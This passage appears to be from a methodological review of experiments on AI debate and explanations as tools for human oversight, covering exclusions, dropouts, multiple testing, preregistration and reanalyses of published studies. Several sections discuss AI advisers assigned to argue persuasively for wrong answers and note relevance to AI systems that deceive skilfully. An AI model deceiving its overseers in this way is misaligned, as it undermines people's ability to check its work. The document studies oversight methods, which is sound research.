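Wickelmaier provides working examples of such simulations in R, a programming language for statistics. The last two lines of the pseudocode follow *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), which shows that the runs used to estimate power also give the exaggeration and the rate of wrong signs. The starting accuracy of 50% is a cautious choice because right-or-wrong answers vary most at that level. The team should also run the simulation with an average benefit of zero to check the false positive rate.

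The least certain assumption is how much debate's benefit varies between questions. If the standard deviation is 25 points instead of 15, the formula gives only 60% power. Doubling the number of judges would raise power to 68%. Spreading the original 200 judges over 96 questions would raise it to 76%, though the AI would have to write more debates.

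## Exclusions, dropouts and the choice of outcome

After collecting the data, researchers decide whose answers to leave out, which measure to emphasise and whether to analyse parts of the sample separately. Even in a well-planned study, each of these decisions can create an effect or hide one.

### Leaving people out after they have had the help

Online studies often include an attention check, a simple question that anyone who read the material should get right, and researchers drop the people who fail it. This keeps the groups comparable if the check comes before they receive different help. After that point, the help can affect who passes, so the people left in each group may no longer be comparable.

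Suppose debate and consultancy are equally good and each has 100 judges. In both groups, 60 judges read carefully and are right 70% of the time, while 40 skim and are right 50% of the time. Fewer skimmers pass the check after a long debate than after a consultancy, where they have to type questions.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All judges | 62 of 100 right (62%) | 62 of 100 right (62%) |
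| Careful judges who pass | 42 of 60 right | 42 of 60 right |
| Skimmers who pass | 5 of 10 right | 15 of 30 right |
| Accuracy after exclusions | 47 of 70 right (67%) | 57 of 90 right (63%) |

Debate now appears 4 points better, and recruiting more judges would not remove the error. The comparison could be unfair even if exclusion rates were equal, because the exclusions might remove 20 skimmers from one protocol and 20 careful judges from the other. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, list such exclusions among the typical ways researchers unwittingly distort their results.

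The safest analysis, called intention-to-treat, compares all participants by the group they were assigned to, including those who failed the check. This dilutes the effect, so if debate adds 10 points for the 80% of judges who read it and nothing for the rest, the average effect is 8 points. For oversight, this may be the more useful figure, since some real judges will skim too.

Dividing the 8 points by 0.8 gives the effect on attentive judges only if 80% is the true share who paid attention. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (Nakamura and Imai, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants received ten tips for spotting false news and then answered three questions about them. About 82% passed each question, but only 66% passed all three. Some who failed one had probably understood most of the advice. If researchers used 66% in the debate example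 when the true share was 80%, they would estimate the effect at about 12 points instead of 10.

Nakamura and Imai show how to estimate the true share from the pattern of agreement between three checks, so their method doesn't work for a study with only one. It also assumes that the checks' errors are unrelated among people with the same true attention and background characteristics, and that the help has no average effect on inattentive people.

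Putting the attention check before the help avoids the problem, but a question asked beforehand can change how people respond to the treatment. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) analyse this risk in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*. A neutral instruction to tick a particular box, however, is unlikely to change how anyone reads a debate.

### From about 690 recruits to 507 judges

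Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people for their five experiments and kept 507, so about 27% are missing from the results. They describe three kinds of exclusion, with different consequences:

- They dropped people who failed an attention check that came between the help and the final answer. This can bias the comparison between protocols.
- They dropped people who finished in a short time. Reading a debate and questioning a consultant take different amounts of time, so this rule can also remove different kinds of people from each group.
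- Where too many judges held the same general belief, a script removed some of them at random. Judges reported this belief before the help, so the removal cannot bias a comparison between judges with the same belief. It mainly costs precision.

The random removal can still affect the raw averages if it changes the mix of beliefs more under one protocol than another. The debate group ended up with 47 judges who held the true general belief and 45 who held the false one, while the consultancy group had 48 and 32. Comparing judges with the same belief, as in the earlier recalculation, avoids this problem. Weighting the answers would have balanced the beliefs without discarding anyone.

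The paper does not break down the exclusions by protocol or reason, and the group sizes in its tables add up to 493, not 507. Readers need to know, for each protocol, how many people started, how many left early, failed the check or finished too quickly, and how many the script removed.

Without those counts, the possible bias is large. If each protocol lost 27% of its judges, about 33 people are missing from the debate group and 29 from the consultancy group. If all the missing debate judges had been wrong and all the missing consultancy judges right, debate would have finished 20 points behind. In the opposite case, it would have finished 33 points ahead. Neither extreme is plausible. If the missing judges had guessed, debate's lead in final accuracy would shrink from 8.9 points to about 6.5. The judges who failed the check probably still gave a final answer, so Carro and colleagues could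 repeat the analysis including them.

### When people leave before the end

Dropouts have to be handled differently from exclusions because they have no final answer to include. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, the study of AI conversations about conspiracy theories, 3.7% of people in the main treatment left without a final rating, compared with about 1% in each of the other two groups, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.011). These figures exclude people whose first connection to the AI failed. So few people left that even the most extreme ratings from all of them could change the comparison with the control group only slightly. Between the case where every missing rating favors the treatment and the case where every one favors the control, the estimated effect differs by 3.7 + 1.0 = 4.7% of the length of the rating scale.

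The reverse can happen in a small study. If 30 of 100 debate judges and 20 of 100 consultancy judges drop out, the difference is not significant (*p* ≈ 0.10), yet the missing people could easily change the result. *Foreign influencer operations* (2026), the plan for an experiment about TikTok, calls for a dropout correction only if dropout rates differ significantly between groups. Reporting the possible effect of dropouts whatever the p-value would be better.

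One correction in that plan is trimming bounds, which the invented attention-check example can illustrate. Suppose that everyone who stays in the study under debate would also have stayed under consultancy. Consultancy's 90 judges then include 20 who would not have stayed under debate. If all 20 were right, the other 70 have an accuracy of 37/70, or 53%. If all 20 were wrong, it is 57/70, or 81%. Debate's accuracy is 67%, so its effect lies between −14 and +14 points, before allowing for sampling error. This range includes the true effect of zero but is too wide to be of much use, so keeping people in the study is more effective than correcting for their absence.

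*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) is a useful model for reporting. It gives the rates of dropout (1% to 6%) and failed attention checks for each group, and discloses that a software error lost the attention-check failure rate for one group.

### Outcomes that disagree

Researchers can measure a protocol's success by final accuracy, improvement, confidence, calibration (how well stated confidence matches accuracy) or speed of learning, and these need not agree. Suppose judges are right 60% of the time under protocol A and always state 60% confidence. Under protocol B they are right 65% of the time but always state 95% confidence. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are

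A: 0.60 × 0.40² + 0.40 × 0.60² = 0.24

B: 0.65 × 0.05² + 0.35 × 0.95² ≈ 0.32

Protocol B does better on accuracy and confidence, while protocol A has the better Brier score. Each measure may be legitimate, but researchers who choose their measure after seeing the results can nearly always find one that favours their method.

*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) tested explanations in Overcooked-AI, a video game in which a person and an AI agent prepare and serve soup together. The agent announced what it was about to do, such as fetching an onion. Fourteen people read these announcements as text, ten heard them spoken, and fourteen played with an agent that announced nothing. Everyone played four 80-second sessions.

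Fernandes and Sardinha had predicted that explanations would improve team performance, but teams with explanations scored 114 points on average and teams without them 125 (*t*(36) = −1.53, *p* = 0.136). The 95% interval for the effect of explanations runs from −25 to +4 points. They then turned to how quickly scores rose, which they call "a more compelling story". Scores rose by 9.3 points per session with explanations and 4.6 without (*p* = 0.087), and they suggest that explanations may help people adapt to the agent.

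The learning rates also have a less favorable interpretation, which is that the teams with explanations improved faster from a lower start and had still not caught up by the end. This holds whether the reported scores are averages over the four sessions or scores from the last session. If they are averages, the fitted lines start at about 100 points with explanations and 118 without, and end at about 128 and 132. If they are last-session scores, the teams with explanations started about 25 points behind and finished 11 behind.

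Explanations may have distracted people at first, or the groups with explanations may have had weaker players by chance. The experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities because explanations began in the first session, which left no baseline score. An initial session with a silent agent for everyone would have provided one. Fernandes and Sardinha acknowledge that their sample was too small to detect medium-sized effects and call the work exploratory. The data give no good evidence that explanations helped performance and do not rule out that they harmed it considerably.

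### Correcting for several tests

If a protocol has no effect, each test still has a 5% chance of a significant result. With *k* independent tests, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 23% for five tests and 49% for 13. The increase is smaller when the outcomes are correlated.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, *k*. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/*k*, the next with 0.05/(*k* − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. With p-values of 0.010, 0.020 and 0.040, only the smallest is significant under Bonferroni, where the threshold is 0.017, but all three are significant under Holm, where the thresholds are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05.

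Fernandes and Sardinha tested 13 ratings of the agent, which gives a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0038. Only the rating of people's bond with the agent met it (*p* = 0.003). People who heard spoken explanations rated that bond at 3.2 out of 7, compared with 4.3 for text and 4.7 for silence. But the study dropped three of its 41 recruits, mostly or entirely for failing attention checks during and after the game. The assignment procedure implies that all three came from the audio group, which would have started with 13 people. Even if all three had given the maximum rating of 7, the audio average would have been only 4.1, so the exclusions did not cause the group's low ranking. They could, however, have made the difference look larger and more certain than it was.

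Carro and colleagues use Holm's correction for multiple comparisons throughout, and the before-and-after gain for debate remains significant at *p* = 0.028. An exact test without correction gives a *p*-value of about 0.003. The gain is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but even a corrected before-and-after test cannot show how much of it debate caused.

The same paper reports significant gains for majority voting and for confidence-weighted voting, both also with *p* = 0.028. The researchers formed the 72 voting groups afterwards from 216 people who had already judged debates in three of the experiments. Because these gains come from the same judges, they are not independent confirmation that debate works, even with corrected *p*-values.

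### One-sided tests

Testing for an effect in only one direction halves the p-value if the result lies in that direction. The learning-rate result would become significant, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.044. But the same prediction, that explanations help, would give the game scores a one-sided p-value of about 0.93. Switching to a one-sided test only where it lowers the p-value doubles the chance of a false positive in the favoured direction.

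Oversight researchers should rarely use one-sided tests, because it is important to know if a protocol makes judges worse. Recchia and colleagues predicted benefits but used two-sided tests, which allowed them to detect harm.

### Two waves, one experiment

In Study 2 by Recchia and colleagues, GPT-4's research guidance had no significant overall effect on accuracy. It appeared harmful in the first recruitment wave (67 people, *p* = 0.027) but not in the second (39 people, *p* = 0.54).

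The published standard deviations and p-values imply effects of about −2.8 points in the first wave and +1.1 in the second. The difference is 3.9 points, with a standard error of about 2.2 and a p-value of about 0.07. For the two other main outcomes, both based on the judges' stated probabilities, the p-value for the difference between waves is about 0.15. Guidance significantly worsened all three outcomes in the first wave, but they are all based on the same answers, so they are not three separate findings.

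The overall result should take precedence because the researchers registered that comparison in advance and it uses all the data. They planned the two waves of recruitment for logistical reasons, not to compare them. They randomly assigned people to guidance in both waves, so combining the waves is legitimate. The combined result is an average over two somewhat different versions of the experiment.

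The changes between the waves suggest a possible explanation. First-wave judges started a 20-minute timer before opening the question, so those with guidance spent some of their research time reading it. Second-wave judges started the timer after reading everything. First-wave judges who finished early also had to use the remaining time to check claims in the AI's answer, whereas second-wave judges could stop. The second wave added a $15 bonus for each correct answer, which may have encouraged more thorough research in both groups.

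Any of these changes could have removed a harmful effect, but they happened together, and different people took part in each wave. The difference may also be due to chance. An experiment that randomly assigned judges to start the timer before or after reading the guidance could test the first explanation.

### What preregistration fixes

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, outcomes, exclusion rules and analyses before collecting the data. This makes it harder to switch outcomes unnoticed and lets readers see which of several results was the main one. In Study 2, Recchia and colleagues had registered both of their analyses of improvement and ranked the simple test (*p* = 0.09) above the mixed model (*p* = 0.010), so they could not present the smaller p-value as the main result.

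A registered method can still be wrong. That mixed model, as explained earlier, probably understated the uncertainty. Fernandes and Sardinha had registered their attention filter, but it removed people after they had heard the explanations. In Study 1, Recchia and colleagues registered a rule that excluded anyone who answered more than three comprehension questions wrongly. The group that read prepared arguments had one extra question, about whether a flaw in the argument for one answer proves the other answer correct, so the rule was slightly stricter for that group, though the effect was probably small.

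Researchers also run into unforeseen problems after registering a plan. Recchia and colleagues had to correct an error in the registered models for Study 1, and added simpler models when some of the originals would not fit. They also widened recruitment after too many people dropped out of the intended pool. In Study 2, they departed from the registered plan by introducing the new bonus, and later added the group of ten who worked without AI. They explain the simpler models in the main text and disclose the other changes in an appendix.

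Such amendments are acceptable if readers can judge whether the results influenced the changes. Researchers should date each change, state whether anyone had already seen the outcomes, and report the original analysis alongside the new one where possible. They can avoid some amendments by registering a fallback for models that do not fit, as Recchia and colleagues did for Study 2, and by running the complete analysis on simulated data before registering it.

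## Which published findings on debate and explanations survive these checks

Much of the evidence on debate with human judges comes from one kind of task. A judge answers a hard question about a science-fiction story of about 5,000 words, choosing between the right answer and a tempting wrong one. The debaters have read the story and can quote from it, while the judge has only a few minutes to read it or cannot see it at all.

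*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gave judges 90 seconds with the story and one written argument for each answer. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments. Neither experiment found that the arguments helped. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) hid the story from the judges and let them question human debaters. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) also hid the story but used AI debaters. Both found that debate helped. Researchers at New York University later ran two small pilots in which people who could not program judged questions about computer code.

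The intervals in the next table are new calculations from the published figures.

| Experiment | Comparison | How the groups formed | Judges and questions | Effect on accuracy (95% interval) | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Quotations with arguments against quotations alone | Judges alternated between conditions in random order | 194 judges, over 1,400 questions | −3 points (about −5 to 0) | Accuracy by condition |
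| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | The same, with counter-arguments | Judges worked under both conditions | 16 judges | −3 or 0 points, depending on the incentives (too little detail for an interval) | Repeated-measures analysis of variance |
| Michael and colleagues | Debate against consultancy, with human advisers | Not random; consultancy began four months later | 19 people, 250 sessions | +10 points (0 to 21) | Test of two proportions, then a mixed model |
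| Khan and colleagues | Debate against no help | One pool of judges | 21 judges, 953 judgements in all | +28 points (12 to 44 on pessimistic assumptions) | Comparison of averages |
| Khan and colleagues | Debate against consultancy | One pool of judges | As above | +10 points (about 1 to 19) | Direct tests between protocols |
| Pilots with code | Debate against consultancy | Every judge did both | 5 judges and 4 questions in each pilot | Margin of error of about 44 points | Descriptive only |

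### Arguments added nothing to quotations

The one-turn experiment had a control that the later ones lacked. Judges alternated between three conditions: the story alone, the story with quotations the debaters had chosen, and the story with both quotations and arguments. Parrish and colleagues report accuracy separately for three types of question. Weighted by the approximate frequency of each type, average accuracy was 67% with the story alone, 73% with quotations, and 71% with quotations and arguments.

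The quotations therefore helped by about 6 points, and the arguments added nothing. Without the middle condition, the experiment would have shown a gain of more than 3 points from debate, with a standard error of about 1 point, and the paper might have concluded that debate helps.

Three judges answered each question in each condition, giving more than 4,400 answers per condition. The interval of −5 to 0 includes a small allowance for repeated answers from the same judges. It excludes any useful benefit from the arguments in this setting, so the null result is informative. However, the setting was hard for debate. Judges typically answered within a minute of opening the story. Of the 91 who completed a follow-up survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, some only after the arguments had misled them.

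The two-turn experiment is weaker evidence. Parrish and colleagues hired 32 judges and kept the 16 who did best in a pilot. Regression to the mean would lower these judges' scores in the main experiment equally with and without arguments, so the selection doesn't bias the comparison. Judges could also abstain. When they answered, they were right 78% of the time with arguments and counter-arguments and 81% without them. When the payments encouraged them to abstain unless they were fairly sure, both figures were 83%.

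None of these differences was significant, but the test's reported degrees of freedom imply only 13 judges. If the effect of the arguments varied between judges with a standard deviation of 8 points, the 95% interval would extend about 5 points on either side of the estimate. The data do not suggest a benefit, but they could not rule out a small one. The abstract's conclusion that "debate is not a helpful format" for such questions rests mainly on the larger experiment.

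### Hiding the story leaves room for a large gain

Khan and colleagues report that human judges were right 60% of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers, and 88% after a debate. Noise cannot explain this 28-point gap. Even if each figure came from only 100 judgements and the design effect were 2, the standard error of the difference would be about 8 points, less than a third of the gap.

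Differences between judges are not a plausible explanation either. Khan and colleagues kept 21 of 30 recruits, choosing them by how much they agreed with one another and how well they explained their decisions. These judges are probably more accurate than average, but even careful readers cannot work out the plot of a story they have not read. The judges also received no feedback during the test, which limited how much they could learn from one question to the next.

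The gain is real, but arguing may not have caused most of it. A judge who can't see the text learns something from any genuine quotation, and Khan and colleagues' debaters used a tool that marked which quotations were genuine. A single consultant raised their judges' accuracy from 60% to 78%, which is 18 of the 28 points gained with debate. Michael and colleagues' judges nearly always started close to 50%, and reached 74% with a consultant and 84% with a debate. In both experiments, judges made roughly two thirds of the gain with only a consultant.

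Neither experiment had a condition with quotations but no arguments, so the positive results do not contradict the earlier null ones. Parrish and colleagues measured what arguments add for a judge who already has the quotations and a little time with the story, whereas Khan and colleagues measured the combined effect of arguments and quotations for a judge who has neither the quotations nor time with the story.

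People who can read these stories at leisure answer about 89% of the hard questions correctly, so judges who read a debate of at most 900 words did almost as well as people who read the whole story. This would be valuable when a supervisor lacks the time to read everything an AI has read. The result is less informative about questions the supervisor could not understand even with all the evidence, since anyone can follow a quotation from a short story. Carro and colleagues note in their summary of earlier work that debate did not consistently beat judges who answered directly when the debaters had no private information, a finding that comes from Kenton and colleagues' AI judges. Carro and colleagues' human judges gained from debates in which nobody hid a text, but by much less than 28 points.

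### A consultant who is wrong half the time

Debate's lead over consultancy is smaller and less robust. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges were correct in about 130 of 154 debates and 71 of 96 consultancies, counts that reproduce the published p-value of 0.04. With one fewer correct judgement after a debate, the p-value would be 0.06.

Michael and colleagues also fitted a mixed model that let judges differ in general skill and in how well they did under each protocol. This is the right structure for repeated judgements, and it gave *p* = 0.0487. But the model has no such terms for the debaters and consultants. The same 19 people filled all the roles, so a few who were especially good at arguing for wrong answers could account for much of consultancy's low accuracy.

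The researchers did not randomise sessions to the two protocols. Debates began in February 2023, but the team developed the consultancy protocol only in June. By then the participants had months of practice with debates and were still learning how to question a consultant, which probably favoured debate. General practice with the stories would have favoured consultancy, because consultancies started later. Six of the 19 participants were also members of the research team and knew the experiment's purpose. Judges saw more of the story in consultancies (5.8%) than in debates (3.5%), so debate's advantage did not come from showing them more text.

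With GPT-4 in place of the human debaters, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. The paper describes this as no difference, but the interval for debate's lead over consultancy is −15 to +10 points. The paper also suggests that more skilled debaters make debate better and consultancy worse. Testing that idea requires comparing debate's lead with human advisers (+10 points) to its lead with AI advisers (−2). The interaction is about 13 points, with an interval from −4 to +29 (*p* ≈ 0.13), so the idea is plausible but unproven.

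Khan and colleagues have stronger evidence for debate's advantage over consultancy. They gave the judge the same total number of words under both protocols and had consultants argue for each answer equally often. Debate did better both when judges read a finished transcript (*p* = 0.001) and when they could ask questions (*p* = 0.048). Each judge made about ten judgements under each protocol. If the tests treated a judge's judgements as independent when their correlation was actually 0.05, the design effect would be 1.45. Correcting for it would raise the p-values to about 0.006 and 0.10, so only the first result would stay significant at the 0.05 level.

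Debate also led by about 10 points in the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues and in the adjusted estimate from Carro and colleagues' data. Chance is unlikely to explain similar estimates from four separate experiments. But all four compared debate with a consultant who argued for the wrong answer half the time, and further experiments with the same comparison would have the same problem.

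Michael and colleagues' results show how much depends on that choice. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, so judges were right in 60% of those sessions. If half the consultants were honest, judges must have been right in about 88% of the honest sessions to reach 74% overall. With a consultant who argues for the truth in a fraction *q* of sessions, accuracy would be

0.60 × (1 − *q*) + 0.88 × *q*

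This equals debate's 84% when *q* is about 0.86. Above that, judges do better with the single adviser. The same calculation for Rahman and colleagues' experiment gives a threshold of about 0.70. An expert who has read the story would probably be right more than 86% of the time, so open consultancy might have matched or beaten debate on these questions. The calculation assumes that judges' trust in the adviser would stay the same. They would probably trust a usually honest adviser more, which would raise their accuracy when the adviser is right and lower it when the adviser is wrong.

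A comparison with two independent advisers is also harder for debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports results for an AI judge on similar reading questions:

| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Double consultancy | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Single consultancy | 73.5% | 56.7% |

Debate beats a single consultant by 9 points on both kinds of question, but beats two consultants who do not respond to each other by only 0.3 and 3.7 points. Most of the advantage therefore came from hearing both sides rather than from the exchange between them. No human experiment with hidden stories has made this comparison, so the proportions could differ for human judges.

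The pilots with code had the opposite problem, because the consultant's lies were too unconvincing. Five judges who had already worked on Khan and colleagues' experiments had to say which of two outputs a piece of code would produce. They could question the AI advisers and use a search engine. Each pilot had ten debates and ten consultancies, far too few to compare the protocols.

The researchers abandoned the project because the models serving as advisers could not argue competently for a wrong answer on easy questions and made too many mistakes on hard ones, whichever side they took. The researchers considered the test invalid because judges did so well in consultancies, and they do not regard the outcome as evidence against debate.

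Stopping there was a sensible use of a pilot, but it reveals a selection effect in this literature. If researchers proceed only with tasks on which a consultant can deceive people, debate will tend to beat consultancy in the experiments they publish. Those experiments are relevant to future AI systems that deceive skilfully, but they do not show how often debate would help with the advisers people have now.

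### Four studies of explanations

Research on explanations covers a wider range of tasks. Gajos and Mamykina (2022) tested whether people learn about nutrition from an AI's explanations (*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*). Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) taught people game strategies that a program had learned (*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*). Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) compared real explanations of chess moves with empty ones (*Not All Explanations are Created Equal*). Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 74 experiments in which people worked with an AI (*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*).

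| Study | Comparison | How the groups formed | People and material | Effect | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gajos and Mamykina | Explanation without a recommendation against right-or-wrong feedback | Random assignment of topics within each person | 221 people, then a replication with 270; 8 topics each | +0.20 in normalised learning (about 0.09 to 0.32) | One score per person and condition |
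| Ai and colleagues | Machine-learned rules against learning alone | Two groups, before and after | Several experiments on two games | Better with simple rules, worse with complex ones | Accuracy on new positions |
| Shymanski and colleagues | Real against empty explanations | Each person in one of three groups | 70 people and 208 attempts after exclusions; 5 test puzzles | Score 26% higher (*p* = 0.024) | Analysis of variance, apparently on attempts |
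| Berger and colleagues | Explanations with feedback against explanations without it | Research teams chose their own designs | 74 studies, 10 of them with feedback | +0.60 standard deviations (0 to 0.94) | Regression across studies |

### A result that held

In the experiments by Gajos and Mamykina, people decided which of two meals contained more of a nutrient such as fat. They answered three questions on each topic, the first alone, the second with whatever help their condition provided, and the third alone to test what they had learned. In the third experiment, a simulated AI gave an explanation, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat, but left people to work out the answer. In one comparison condition, people were told only whether their answer was right.

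The outcome was normalised change. If a person's share of correct answers rises, it is

(after − before)/(1 − before)

and if the share falls, the denominator is the "before" score instead. With eight topics split between three conditions, each share rests on only two or three questions. Someone who goes from one right out of two to two out of two scores 1, while someone who goes from none to one scores 0.5, although both improved by one question.

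This measure can also show learning where there is none. If a person answers two questions before and two after, with a 70% chance of getting each one right, it averages about +0.08. Gajos and Mamykina avoided this problem by assigning topics to conditions at random, so the distortion affects every condition equally.

Learning averaged 0.34 with the AI's explanation and 0.14 with right-or-wrong feedback (*p* = 0.0007). The study had enough participants to detect the small effect it was designed to detect, and the analysis counted each person once per condition. The researchers repeated the experiment with new people, and every significant difference remained significant. The participant table lists 270 people for the replication, but its recruitment and gender counts add up to 300, a discrepancy that does not affect the conclusion.

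The paper claims more broadly that people learn from an explanation alone but not from an explanation with a recommendation. These two designs were tested in different experiments. In the first experiment, learning was only 0.02 higher with an explanation and a recommendation than with right-or-wrong feedback. In the third, explanations alone improved learning by 0.20 over the same kind of feedback. The difference between these two benefits, estimated from the published tests, is about 0.19, with a standard error of roughly 0.08 (*p* ≈ 0.02).

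Participants were not randomly assigned to the experiments. Unpaid volunteers made up 86% of the first sample but only 16% of the third, and the rest were paid workers. The replication reduces this concern because all its participants were volunteers and explanations alone still worked. A difference in screen design remains, with arrows pointing to the explanation in one design and to the recommended answer in the other.

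The paper also warns that explanations may mainly help people who enjoy thinking hard. These people learned more than others from the AI's explanations (*p* = 0.02), but the difference was not significant in the other two conditions. The paper compares which differences were significant instead of testing whether the difference varied between conditions (the interaction), so the warning is less secure than the main result. The simulated AI was always right, so the experiments show that people can learn from correct explanations but don't test whether explanations help them notice an AI's errors.

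### Helpful and harmful rules

Ai and colleagues used a game that had the same structure as noughts and crosses but looked different, so that players could not rely on familiar tactics. A program learned rules for winning, and the researchers turned these into text and pictures. Under one rule, the player makes a move that creates exactly two "pairs" and leaves the opponent with none. A pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third space is empty.

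People who received short rules that were easy to carry out did significantly better on new positions than people who learned from examples alone, while those who received rules that were longer or harder to carry out did significantly worse. Only the comparison with unaided learners could reveal this harm, because practice may still have raised their scores.

Ai and colleagues attribute the difference to the complexity of the rules. One effect is a significant benefit and the other a significant harm, so they do differ, and this is not the usual mistake of comparing a significant result with a nonsignificant one. But rules for winning several moves ahead are more complex and also apply to harder positions. Randomly assigning people a simple or a complex explanation of the same strategy would separate the effect of complexity from that of difficulty.

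### Real and empty explanations of chess moves

Shymanski and colleagues argue that comparing an explanation with no explanation is too easy a test, because any plausible sentence may please people. They gave one group real explanations ("This forks the king and rook with your pawn") and another group empty ones ("This move is the most advantageous"). A third group saw only the recommended moves. After practising, everyone tried five chess puzzles without help.

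The average test score, which is higher for fewer moves and shorter times, was 0.129 with real explanations, 0.102 with empty ones and 0.110 with none. Only the difference between real and empty explanations was significant. The data therefore do not show that people learned more from real explanations than from the moves alone.

Even the significant difference is doubtful. The researchers dropped attempts that were unfinished, took more than five minutes or contained more than ten mistakes, which left 208 of 371. They dropped nearly the same share of attempts in each group, but the number of people fell from 37 to 25 with real explanations and from 31 to 25 with empty ones. If the people removed were the weakest players, the exclusions raised the average most in the group that did better.

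The 208 attempts came from 70 people, about three each, and the analysis appears to treat them as independent. If attempts by the same person had a correlation of 0.3, which is plausible for a skill such as chess, the p-value would rise from 0.024 to about 0.1.

Shymanski and colleagues also observe that scores fell by 21% from practice to test with empty explanations but rose by 2% with real ones. However, people were already receiving the explanations during practice, so the practice score is not a baseline. The group with empty explanations also did unusually well in practice, so its score could fall further.

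The paper's main hypothesis was that people would be as satisfied with empty explanations as with real ones. The researchers counted it as supported because the difference was not significant. But with 32 and 35 respondents in these groups, the survey had 80% power only for a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a moderate one. The survey also didn't show that people preferred empty explanations to none, the pitfall the researchers had set out to demonstrate. Their proposal to use empty explanations as a control is still good, because it holds constant the interruption and the amount of reading.

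### Seventy-four studies and ten with feedback

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Berger and colleagues suspected that participants had too little chance to learn when to trust the AI. They checked whether each study in the meta-analysis told participants the right answer after each case, and only 10 of the 74 did so in any experimental condition.

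In studies with explanations, people and AI together performed 0.31 standard deviations below the better of the two alone when people got no feedback (95% credible interval −0.48 to −0.11), and 0.30 above when they did (−0.18 to 0.48). The difference between these estimates is large, but its interval reaches zero. The estimate with feedback also comes from only 24 results in at most ten studies, and results from the same study tend to resemble each other.

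More data of this kind would not settle the question, because no study varied feedback at random. Researchers who give feedback may also choose easier tasks, run longer sessions or use a weaker AI. A weaker AI matters because Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI combinations did better when people outperformed the AI. Berger and colleagues added such characteristics to their model one at a time, and the direction of the effect never changed. This makes it less likely that any one of them explains the effect, but several together, or one that nobody coded, could still do so. Berger and colleagues describe their results as correlational and call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

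Regression to the mean biases the measure itself. Suppose that people alone, the AI alone and the combination are all truly 70% accurate, and that the first two estimates each have a standard error of 4 points. The higher of the two will average about 72.3%, because choosing the higher score favors estimates that chance has pushed up. The combination will then appear to fall 2.3 points short on average. If small studies use observed scores to choose the better of the two, they will tend to make collaboration look worse than it is.

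### Replacing people with AI judges

AI judges seem to solve the problem of small samples. Carro and colleagues analysed 507 human decisions and more than 75,000 AI decisions. If all the AI decisions were independent, the standard error of their overall accuracy would be below 0.2 percentage points.

The models' answers are far from independent. The debates covered 100 claims on ten topics. If the benefit of debate varies between claims with a standard deviation of 15 points, the choice of claims alone adds a standard error of 1.5 points to the average benefit, however often each model answers. Running the same model again also does not add a new judge, as recruiting another person would.

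The effect of debate also varied between models, helping GPT-5.2 but harming Claude Sonnet 4. Based on the published p-values, the two effects differ by about 12 points, with a standard error of 4.4 (*p* ≈ 0.007). An average over AI judges therefore depends on which models the researchers pick, and a newer version may respond differently.

Most of Carro and colleagues' AI judges did not show the gain that people did. The experiments by Khan and colleagues went the other way:

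| Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Debate's lead over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 10 points |
| AI | 48% | 54% | 76% | 22 points |

Here the AI judges ranked the protocols in the same order as people did, but debate's lead over consultancy was twice as large with AI judges as with human ones. AI judges understated the benefit of debate in one set of experiments and overstated its lead in another, so researchers cannot predict human results by applying a fixed correction to AI results. A large AI sample can measure AI judges' performance precisely, but researchers need human participants to learn how much AI and human judges differ.

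AI judges can also be biased. Khan and colleagues found that theirs favoured certain positions and longer answers, so they ran each debate twice with the order swapped and imposed strict word limits.

AI judges are the right ones to test when a developer plans to have a weaker AI reward a stronger one during training, as in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Researchers studying human oversight can use AI judges to find faulty questions, test the software and discard debates in which one side argues incoherently. They can then give people a random sample of the same questions under each protocol and check whether the difference between protocols is similar for human and AI judges.
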